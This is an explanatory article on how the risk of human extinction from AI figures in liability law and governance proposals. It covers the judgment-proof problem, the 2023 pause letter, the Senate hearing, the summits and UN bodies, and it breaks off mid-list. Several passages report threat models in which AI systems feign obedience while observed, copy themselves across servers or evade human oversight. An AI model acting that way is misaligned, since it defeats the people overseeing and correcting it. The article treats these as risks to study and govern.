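# Existential risk in AI liability and governance proposals

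## What the existential-risk framing is and why extinction defeats ordinary liability

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers developed the idea to discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers to the whole species. Since 2023 it has been prominent in arguments about artificial intelligence. Diplomats have raised it at summits and in United Nations bodies, legislators have written it into statutes on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), and legal scholars have used it in proposals about who should pay when an AI system does harm. The existential-risk framing is the practice of presenting AI policy mainly as a way to prevent extinction or permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

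Existential risk poses a particular problem for liability law, which makes somebody pay after harm has occurred. After an extinction, nobody would remain to pay or to collect.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies the term to outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow, because people who study these risks also worry about other outcomes that seem about as bad. Her examples include a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

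A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large but survivable harm. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable" and gave the example of a world war fought with conventional weapons. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that an endurable disaster may still be the end for a persecuted ethnic group. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field, observes that genocide is by definition not an existential risk in Bostrom's scheme. The distinction between catastrophic and existential risk therefore depends on what happens to the species as a whole and is a poor guide to how much people suffer. Legislators have mostly addressed catastrophic risk, using thresholds in deaths or dollars.

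### Possible, likely enough, and first in line

People who use the existential-risk framing often conflate three claims that each need their own support: that AI could cause extinction, that the chance is large enough to matter, and that AI policy should centre on preventing it.

Possibility is the easiest of these to establish, because it requires only a coherent account of how the event might happen. An event can be possible even if its odds are one in a billion.

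There is no track record from which to calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reported that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had looked into it. These estimates cover all causes, not AI alone, and he acknowledged that they rest heavily on subjective judgment. He also argued that a reassuring calculation may be wrong, and that the chance of an error can exceed the risk calculated. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the disaster has a 10% chance. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure. This is a sound reason to distrust very small estimates, but it is less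 useful for finding the right one, since somebody has to guess both the one in a thousand and the 10%.

The claim about priority rests on an expected-value argument. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with at least a billion people on it, which allows for some 10^16 human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point then has an expected value of 10^8 lives. From such calculations he derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The arithmetic assumes that the value of lives adds up and that future lives count as much as present ones. Greaves points out that people dispute how large the loss from extinction would be, and even whether it would be a loss. Some theories of population ethics give less weight to people who would never exist, and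 others put reducing suffering far ahead of increasing happiness. The calculation also multiplies the stakes by the reduction in risk, so a law that doesn't reduce the risk has no expected value on this calculation, however high the stakes. Somebody can therefore think that AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity and still want policy to address other problems first, because no current proposal seems likely to change that 1%.

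The argument from liability law needs much less than this. It goes through without any future generations.

### Liability as a price

Tort law, the law of accidents and other civil wrongs, works mainly through ex post liability, which lets victims sue for compensation after harm has occurred. Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, through licences, tests, audits and reporting duties. Economists tend to see liability as a way of putting a price on danger, because a firm that endangers strangers has no financial reason to reduce the risk unless it has to pay for the harm.

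If a factory has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would do $100 million of damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year. A safety valve that costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance saves $500,000 a year in expected harm, so it is worth having. An owner who has to pay for the damage from any explosion has the same reason to buy it. Shavell (2005) states the general result in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics. If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm, the best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. An owner who always pays *h* will minimise the same sum.

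Under strict liability the owner pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence the owner pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so an owner who fits the valve owes nothing for the explosions that happen anyway. According to Shavell, negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Both rules can induce the right amount of care, but they differ in how much of the dangerous activity goes on. Strict liability makes the owner pay for the $500,000 a year of expected harm that remains after the valve is fitted. Negligence leaves that loss with the neighbours, so the owner may run a factory that is not worth its full cost. A court applying negligence also has to work out what reasonable care would have been, which is harder than measuring the damage.

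A defendant who loses normally pays compensatory damages, which repay the victim's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. Shavell thinks they are generally harmful because they make firms too cautious, but he makes an exception for injurers who often escape liability. If a polluter pays in only one case out of four, charging it four times the harm in that case restores the right incentive.

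### When the firm cannot pay

All this assumes that the defendant can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when the defendant can't. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, and so has no financial reason to prevent the other $70,000 of harm. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof", and the judgment-proof problem is that liability deters such defendants less.

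In an invented example with round numbers, an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay 1% of $50 billion, which is $0.5 billion, or 5% of the expected harm. The table varies the size of the disaster while keeping the firm's assets and the 1% risk fixed.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Firm's expected payment | Share the firm bears |
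|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Extinction | no agreed figure | $0 | 0% |

In the $1 trillion case, a firm that considers only its own finances takes too little care and goes ahead with projects whose expected harm exceeds their value. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and halves the risk. It reduces expected harm by $5 billion but the firm's expected payments by only $0.25 billion, so the firm will not take it. (In symbols, the firm now minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, where *y* is its assets.) The firm will also go ahead with a project worth $3 billion to it, because its expected payment is only $0.5 billion, even though the expected harm is $10 billion. Shavell's example was an electric utility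 with $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is milder under negligence. If the precaution cost $0.4 billion instead of $2 billion, the firm would still refuse it under strict liability, because it would save only $0.25 billion in expected liability. Under negligence, the firm would take the precaution if a court would count it as reasonable care, because doing so would eliminate the whole $0.5 billion of expected liability. At $2 billion, the firm would refuse under either rule.

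Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, and $9.5 billion of that would go towards harm the firm would not otherwise pay for.

This simple model leaves out reputation and managers who would be horrified to cause a trillion dollars of damage, whatever the financial consequences for their company. It describes the deterrent effect of the threat of damages, which is small at this scale.

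### Extinction as the limiting case

In the last row of the table, the payment falls to zero because extinction would leave no plaintiff, court, defendant or insurer. Even a firm with $50 trillion would expect to pay nothing. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". Uninsurable risks are those of harm so large that no firm or insurer could pay the damages. For many such risks, the state is the payer of last resort and ends up funding relief after a disaster whether or not it promised to, so it has a financial reason to make firms careful beforehand. Trout notes that existential risks remove even this reason, because governments are judgment proof as well.

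Extinction would also kill the people who run the firm, so they presumably have a motive for caution. However, that motive does not come from the threat of paying damages, and it reflects only their own share of the loss.

Liability is exactly zero only in the case of extinction. Under the permanent totalitarian regime Greaves describes, there would be many victims and perhaps some kind of courts, but no court could make the regime compensate them. Some liability might remain in milder cases (she includes extreme climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support).

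Liability loses most of its deterrent effect at harms far smaller than extinction. If the harm is $1 trillion, the firm already ignores 95% of it, and extinction removes its liability for the other 5%. So a reader who finds extinction far-fetched can still accept nearly all of the judgment-proof argument. The possibility of extinction matters more for the choice of remedy. Shavell discusses several that might work after a survivable disaster: requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets, extending liability to parent companies, imprisoning the people responsible, and compensating victims from a public fund. Each depends on assets or institutions that survive the event.

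### Four responses

If the threat of paying for the catastrophe cannot deter the firm, the law needs another way to influence it beforehand. The law can intervene before harm occurs, make the firm pay for that risk in cases involving smaller harms, require insurance, or forbid the activity.

Acting before harm occurs usually means setting safety rules. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between rules and liability on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would face suit, and what each system costs to run. For extinction, ability to pay and exposure to suit favour regulation as strongly as they can. Knowledge may well favour liability, since a developer is likely to know more about its own models than a regulator does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983)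 had already found that neither is sufficient alone, regulation because the regulator lacks knowledge of the risk and liability because injurers escape suit or cannot pay.

The state can also charge for risk in advance. A firm that could never pay for a disaster may be able to pay its *expected* cost, and Shavell's survey proposes a tax on that basis. Pollution with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm would carry a tax of $10,000, which a firm with $100,000 can afford. The AI developer could likewise pay a $10 billion tax out of its $50 billion. But someone has to estimate the probability of harm and, for extinction, also put a value on the harm.

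Courts could charge the firm through near-miss cases, which are lawsuits over limited harm caused by a failure that could have been catastrophic. The firm still has money in such a case, whereas after the catastrophe itself it has lost everything and multiplying the damages would be pointless. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that punitive damages in near-miss cases should include the missing charge, which is $9.5 billion in the example. If there is an even chance that a near miss comes first, the court would have to add $19 billion, which the firm can pay. If the chance is one in ten, the court would have to add $95 billion, and the firm would be judgment proof again. The method does not work for a failure that gives no warning.

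Compulsory insurance turns the distant threat into a premium due now. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that it tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their level of care and less careful when insurers cannot. But an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, and it will never pay a claim for extinction, so the fair premium for that risk is zero. Insurance can cover a trillion-dollar disaster if someone can raise the capital, but a rule has to set the charge for extinction risk. Trout proposes that the state charge a mandatory fee on each large training run.

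A ban can stop a project that isn't worth its risks even with the precautions that safety rules require. Suppose a regulator orders the $2 billion precaution. The risk falls to 0.5% and the expected harm to $5 billion, of which the firm expects to pay $0.25 billion. Its $3 billion project is still profitable, so the firm continues, and society is $4 billion worse off in expectation than if it had stopped. A ban would prevent that loss, but if the same project were worth $20 billion, a ban would forgo an expected net benefit of $13 billion. If the potential harm is extinction rather than a $1 trillion loss, the comparison requires both a probability and a value for everything that would be lost, and people who disagree about either are likely to disagree about the ban.

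## How extinction warnings became a policy argument, up to 2023

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, attempted comparisons of this kind in *Catastrophe* (2004). The book covers asteroid strikes, accidents in particle accelerators, bioterrorism and, more briefly, machines that escape human control. Posner wanted governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to all of them. Where nobody could supply a probability, he suggested dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, which gives roughly the probability implied by that spending. Officials can then judge whether that probability is believable.

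Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument that AI poses an existential risk to a wide audience. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century: one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand from nuclear war.

A few research centres took the idea to officials. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Ord, who worked there, advised the World Health Organization and the UK Prime Minister's Office. A similar centre opened at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that dates from 2014, lobbied on legislation directly. In November 2022 it asked the European Union for strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI systems (Future of Life Institute, 2022). Although the institute was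 worried about extinction, it argued on ordinary consumer-protection grounds that liability protects people's rights and encourages firms to make safer products.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute became much better known four months later with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

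Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed. The early list was unreliable. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that people had maliciously added false names before it was ready to publish, and said that not all the signatories agreed with everything in the letter.

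The letter's signatories asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization", but the word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. They wanted developers to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard of proof, which is much stricter than a cost-benefit analysis would require. They wanted governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, require auditing, and establish "liability for AI-caused harm", but did not specify strict liability or negligence. In April, the Future of Life Institute repeated most of these requests in a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023).

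### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*), Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, and asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.

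Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that mandatory labels on AI-generated images do not require a licensing scheme. Altman agreed. He wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023. His case for a licence therefore depended on risks that had not yet appeared. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models need a licence would be to measure the computing power that goes into them, but he preferred to define the capabilities that matter, such as manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents.

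Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from a commission. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. IBM's Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary. The company wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. This approach works well against a biased hiring tool, because the law can regulate hiring, but a rule about uses comes too late if a model copies itself out of the laboratory before anybody has put it to use.

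Senator Josh Hawley instead suggested a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to go to court, including through class actions. Agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, he said, so "why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is what matters, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion. Montgomery said IBM favoured making liability depend on reasonable care, which is the negligence standard. Hawley's examples were medical and election misinformation, and his proposal makes sense for those harms because the victims are still there to sue.

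The senators hardly discussed extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence is probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Near the end, Hawley listed the risks he had heard: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. Support for licensing at the hearing did not imply agreement that AI might kill everyone. Several senators said they wanted to avoid repeating their failure to regulate social media.

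### One sentence in May, a paper in October

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested using one sentence so that more people could agree to it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed, along with more than 100 professors of AI. So did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Altman had said at the hearing that the letter's frame was wrong and that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed pause.

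The Statement contains no proposal for a particular law, so people who wanted a worldwide ban could sign it alongside people who only wanted more research money. This helps to explain the range of signatories, and it means their signatures are evidence of concern about extinction but not of support for any remedy. Critics disputed the probabilities and suspected the executives of self-interest. UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the Statement and said his government was looking at it very carefully. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July, and Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November.

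*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing policy proposals shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Its 24 authors included a third Turing Award winner (Andrew Yao), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

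Bengio and colleagues describe how a catastrophe might happen. Companies are building systems that act on their own to pursue goals, and nobody knows how to make such systems reliably share complex human values. A system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across the world's servers and exploit security flaws in the software that runs banks, supply chains and armies. Or people might simply hand over control, because checking an AI system's decisions is slow and expensive. The list of possible results includes large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation of humanity, and ends with extinction. They also argue for addressing present harms such as discrimination.

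Four arguments connect warnings like these to a demand for legislation. Most of the 2023 documents rely on more than one, usually without separating them.

### The expected-value argument

1. Extinction would be a loss of some very large value, *V*.
2. A proposed law would reduce the probability of extinction by some amount, *d*.
3. A government should adopt the law if *d* × *V* is greater than what the law costs.
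4. *V* is so large that the law passes this test even if *d* is tiny.

Bostrom gets his *V* from future generations. A US regulator can make the argument using Americans alive today and the value of a statistical life, which federal agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure was $13.2 million for 2023 and $13.7 million for 2024. It is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

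At about $13 million each, 340 million Americans come to $4,420 trillion. The table multiplies that by different reductions in the risk.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected American lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.4 million | $44 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | $442 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points | 3,400 | $44 billion |
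| 0.0001 percentage points | 340 | $4.4 billion |

Suppose a licensing law would cost the country $100 billion, including the products it delays. By Posner's method, the law is worth 44 times its cost if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but less than half its cost if it cuts the risk by only 0.001 points, in which case the government should reject it. The law breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0023 percentage points, or 1 in 44,000, which is $100 billion divided by $4,420 trillion.

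The value of *d* is the probability of extinction without the law, multiplied by the share of that risk the law would remove. If a law would remove 1% of the risk, someone who starts from 10% (Ord's figure, although his covers more than extinction) gets a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, while someone who starts from 0.1% gets 0.001 points. They can agree about the law's effect and the value of life and still disagree by a factor of 100 about what the law is worth. The 1% is also a guess, since nobody has measured how much a licensing law reduces extinction risk.

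Other assumptions matter less. If the danger lies 30 years away, discounting at 3% a year cuts the values in the table by a bit more than half. Valuing all eight billion lives at the American figure multiplies them by about 24. The top row is also doubtful because it implies that each American would pay $130,000 to remove a one-percentage-point risk, when the country's annual output is a little over $80,000 a head. A figure derived from small risks probably doesn't apply to one that large.

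A law that slows AI development can also lead to deaths, since Bengio and colleagues expect that well-managed AI could help cure diseases. If the law delays a treatment that would have saved 5,000 Americans, the loss is greater than the 3,400 expected lives saved by cutting extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points, but smaller than the 340,000 saved by cutting it by 0.1 points.

The first three premises seem reasonable for a government that already uses cost-benefit analysis. The fourth is false as a general claim, because whether the law passes depends on how small *d* is. The calculation does show that a small probability is no reason to ignore the problem. A 1 in 10,000 reduction would be worth $442 billion on official figures, even without counting future people.

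### Irreversibility

1. People usually make dangerous technologies safe by learning from failures.
2. After extinction, or a permanent loss of control, nobody could correct the mistake.
3. So safety measures against those failures have to work the first time.
4. Governments should therefore require evidence of safety before anyone builds or releases a system that might fail in this way.

This argument works without assigning a value to human life, but the probability must be more than negligible. Otherwise, the same reasoning would block any activity that could conceivably lead to disaster. Bengio and colleagues add that the time to act is limited, since societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change and for AI "decades could be too long".

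Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, acknowledged that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure of its models. The company therefore released them gradually, to learn from failures and from how people used them. At the same hearing, Marcus suggested that a company might find problems sooner by releasing a system to a million people, or ten million, before a hundred million.

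This answers the argument only if small failures come first and resemble the large one. If a model that might one day escape human control makes clumsy attempts while it is still weak, gradual release will reveal the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. Developers have discovered some capabilities only well after release, and future systems might learn to feign obedience. A system that behaves well because it is being observed would pass every small trial. They acknowledged that feigned obedience was mostly theoretical in 2023. Near-miss lawsuits, like gradual release, depend on small failures coming first and resembling the large one.

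Irreversibility also favours delay, since a government can lift a pause but cannot undo an extinction. But the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are irreversible too, so a long delay is justified only if it removes a large enough risk.

### Competition between developers

The pause letter's signatories described an "out-of-control race". The argument is that each developer gains by releasing a powerful system first, safety work takes time and money, and outsiders would bear most of the harm from an accident. Even a developer that wants to be careful is therefore under pressure to do less safety work than it thinks right. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and a rival that skipped such tests would have gained six months. Bengio and colleagues compare such firms to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. They see the same pressure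 on users of AI, because companies, governments and armies that keep humans checking every decision may lose to those that do not.

Competition is a strong argument against relying on voluntary restraint. A rule that binds every developer in a country stops any of them from gaining an advantage over the others by being careless, and liability does the same as long as they can pay. But countries compete too, which is a reason not to regulate alone. Blumenthal warned at the hearing that the rest of the world would not pause. Altman said one danger of regulation was that China or somebody else might move ahead. He still thought the United States could set standards with global effect because of its power over companies and the supply of chips, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. Competition therefore supports national rules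 most clearly when the leading developers are all in one country, or when other countries adopt similar rules.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

The Statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already spend money on preventing both without waiting for the worst case to occur, and the comparison implies that they should treat AI the same way if it could do harm on the same scale.

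It is reasonable to argue that AI deserves attention alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the argument doesn't require the three risks to be equally probable. But the evidence behind them is quite different. Pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed very large numbers of people, and scientists understand how. In 2023 the case for extinction by AI rested on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI was a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, but much harder to check.

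The comparison is less useful for choosing a law. Graham's nuclear example was power plant licensing, which concerns accidents at private facilities. Preventing nuclear war depends mostly on treaties and deterrence between states, and preventing pandemics depends on surveillance and early reporting. Durbin also noted that the US government was involved in nuclear technology from the first day, whereas private companies developed modern AI.

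### What the October paper asked for

Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and monitoring of supercomputers. Before release, regulators would also test the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, such as self-replication or helping people to make pandemic pathogens. Small and predictable models would be exempt from most of this oversight. Bengio and colleagues also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

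For exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could circumvent human control, governments should be ready to license development and to pause it in response to worrying capabilities. These powers follow from the irreversibility argument. A licence lets a regulator refuse development before the risk exists, and the power to pause covers dangers that emerge during training. The *Science* version went further and put the burden of proof on developers, who would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Marcus had proposed something similar in May, modelled on the approval of new drugs.

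Liability has a more limited role. Developers and owners of frontier models would answer for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". This standard resembles negligence and is weaker than the strict liability the Future of Life Institute had requested in 2022. But Bengio and colleagues also say that frontier models develop capabilities nobody foresaw, so a developer could cite them in court to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. The tests before release would partly close this gap, because a developer whose model had shown a dangerous capability in testing would struggle to make that argument. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) likewise called safety and liability "intertwined concepts". Neither document solves the problem of a developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes, but licensing and the power to halt development do not depend on the developer's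 assets.

The last instrument was for the period before any of this became law. Companies would publish if-then commitments, which name the safety measures they will take if their models turn out to have particular dangerous capabilities. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model that can replicate itself until specified protections are in place. Such commitments avoid much of the dispute about how likely extinction is. Two people who put the risk at 10% and 0.1% can agree on what to do if a test finds a dangerous capability, and the second expects the promise to be almost no burden. But the companies making these promises are under competitive pressure, and Bengio and colleagues wanted outsiders to scrutinise the commitments until regulation was in place.

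## Summits and the United Nations, 2023 to early 2026

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, from the most capable models, but does not use the word "extinction". It also mentions "unintended issues of control", a diplomatic term for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

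The declaration created no duties. The governments promised to study frontier risks together and to develop safety policies that could differ between countries. The declaration also covered bias, privacy and helping developing countries build AI capacity. Growth and access were therefore on the agenda from the start, and over the next three summits they largely displaced safety.

### The four summit texts

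| Summit | Strongest words about harm | Main promise | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Joint research on frontier risks | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "severe risks" | Proposals for risk thresholds | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Wider access and sustainable AI | United States, United Kingdom |
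| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Voluntary schemes for access, skills and growth | No major AI power |

The ministers who met in Seoul wrote of "severe" risks, a weaker word than "catastrophic", but they explained what they meant. Their statement, in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen AI companies promised to set their own thresholds, according to the UK Government. MLex reported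 in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

The Seoul summit was more useful to lawmakers than the one at Bletchley Park because it went beyond warning of catastrophe, which nobody can test a model for, and named behavior that a laboratory can test for, such as a model copying itself. A law can impose a duty based on the result of such a test.

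The Paris statement contained no thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories set out six priorities, including narrower digital divides, better jobs and environmentally sustainable AI. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but named only one risk they would keep addressing, the effect of AI on "information integrity". Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union among the signatories, and reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Their reasons were nearly opposite. US Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

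India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The passage closest to the earlier safety agenda concerns "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recommends industry-led voluntary measures. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of a few pages. Leading AI companies again made promises, this time to provide evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs.

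The United States signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the American signature as evidence that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell thought any commitments were better than none and wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

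The new US administration that took office in January 2025 does not fully explain the change, because the Paris text was already weak on safety and the United States did not sign it. The hosts also had their own priorities. France wanted investment, and India spoke for countries that want to use AI but mostly do not build frontier models. The number of endorsers more than tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and it is easier to get 92 endorsers to agree on a text that requires almost nothing of them. Governments did not necessarily think catastrophe had become less likely. They may have kept worrying about it privately while using the summits for other business.

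### From the Security Council to a scientific panel

The UN also used stronger language at first. On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the members that the creators of AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He backed a new UN body modelled on the agencies for nuclear energy, aviation or climate science, and called for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that kill without human control. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, and the members adopted nothing at the meeting.

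Guterres then appointed a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts, who published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an agency with powers of inspection, though they thought states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Their most quoted finding was that seven countries had taken part in all of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries had taken part in none.

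That month the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Pact's opening refers to "rising catastrophic and existential risks" in general, not only those from AI. On AI, the Compact calls for balanced, inclusive and risk-based governance, and it commits states to creating the scientific panel and the dialogue.

The General Assembly set up the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which passed without a vote. Arab News, in *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, reported that member states feared AI could threaten democracy and human rights. Under the resolution (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), the panel's 40 experts produce one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular themes.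 They present the report to the Global Dialogue and, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), give updates on their work up to twice a year.

The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore write that no known test can rule out a model escaping human control, and compare the evidence on licensing and liability, but it could not tell governments to adopt either. Its mandate also excludes military uses, including the autonomous weapons that Guterres wanted to ban. The panel is limited to "existing research" and has no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results. This last limit may matter most for extinction risk, since developers hold much of the evidence about their newest models and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

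The United States had turned against the panel by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its members over US opposition by 117 votes to 2. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the US delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to how the UN had chosen the members. The panel has no authority over AI, so the first objection makes sense only as a worry about what the panel might lead to. That worry has some basis, because climate treaties followed from climate assessments.

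### Three appeals in 2025

While diplomats were settling for a panel that gives no advice, scientists and campaigners asked for much more. In May 2025 an expert group reported to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents, on artificial general intelligence. Jerome Glenn, a futurist, led the group, and Bengio and Russell were members. They listed existential risk alongside new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and extreme concentration of power. They asked for:

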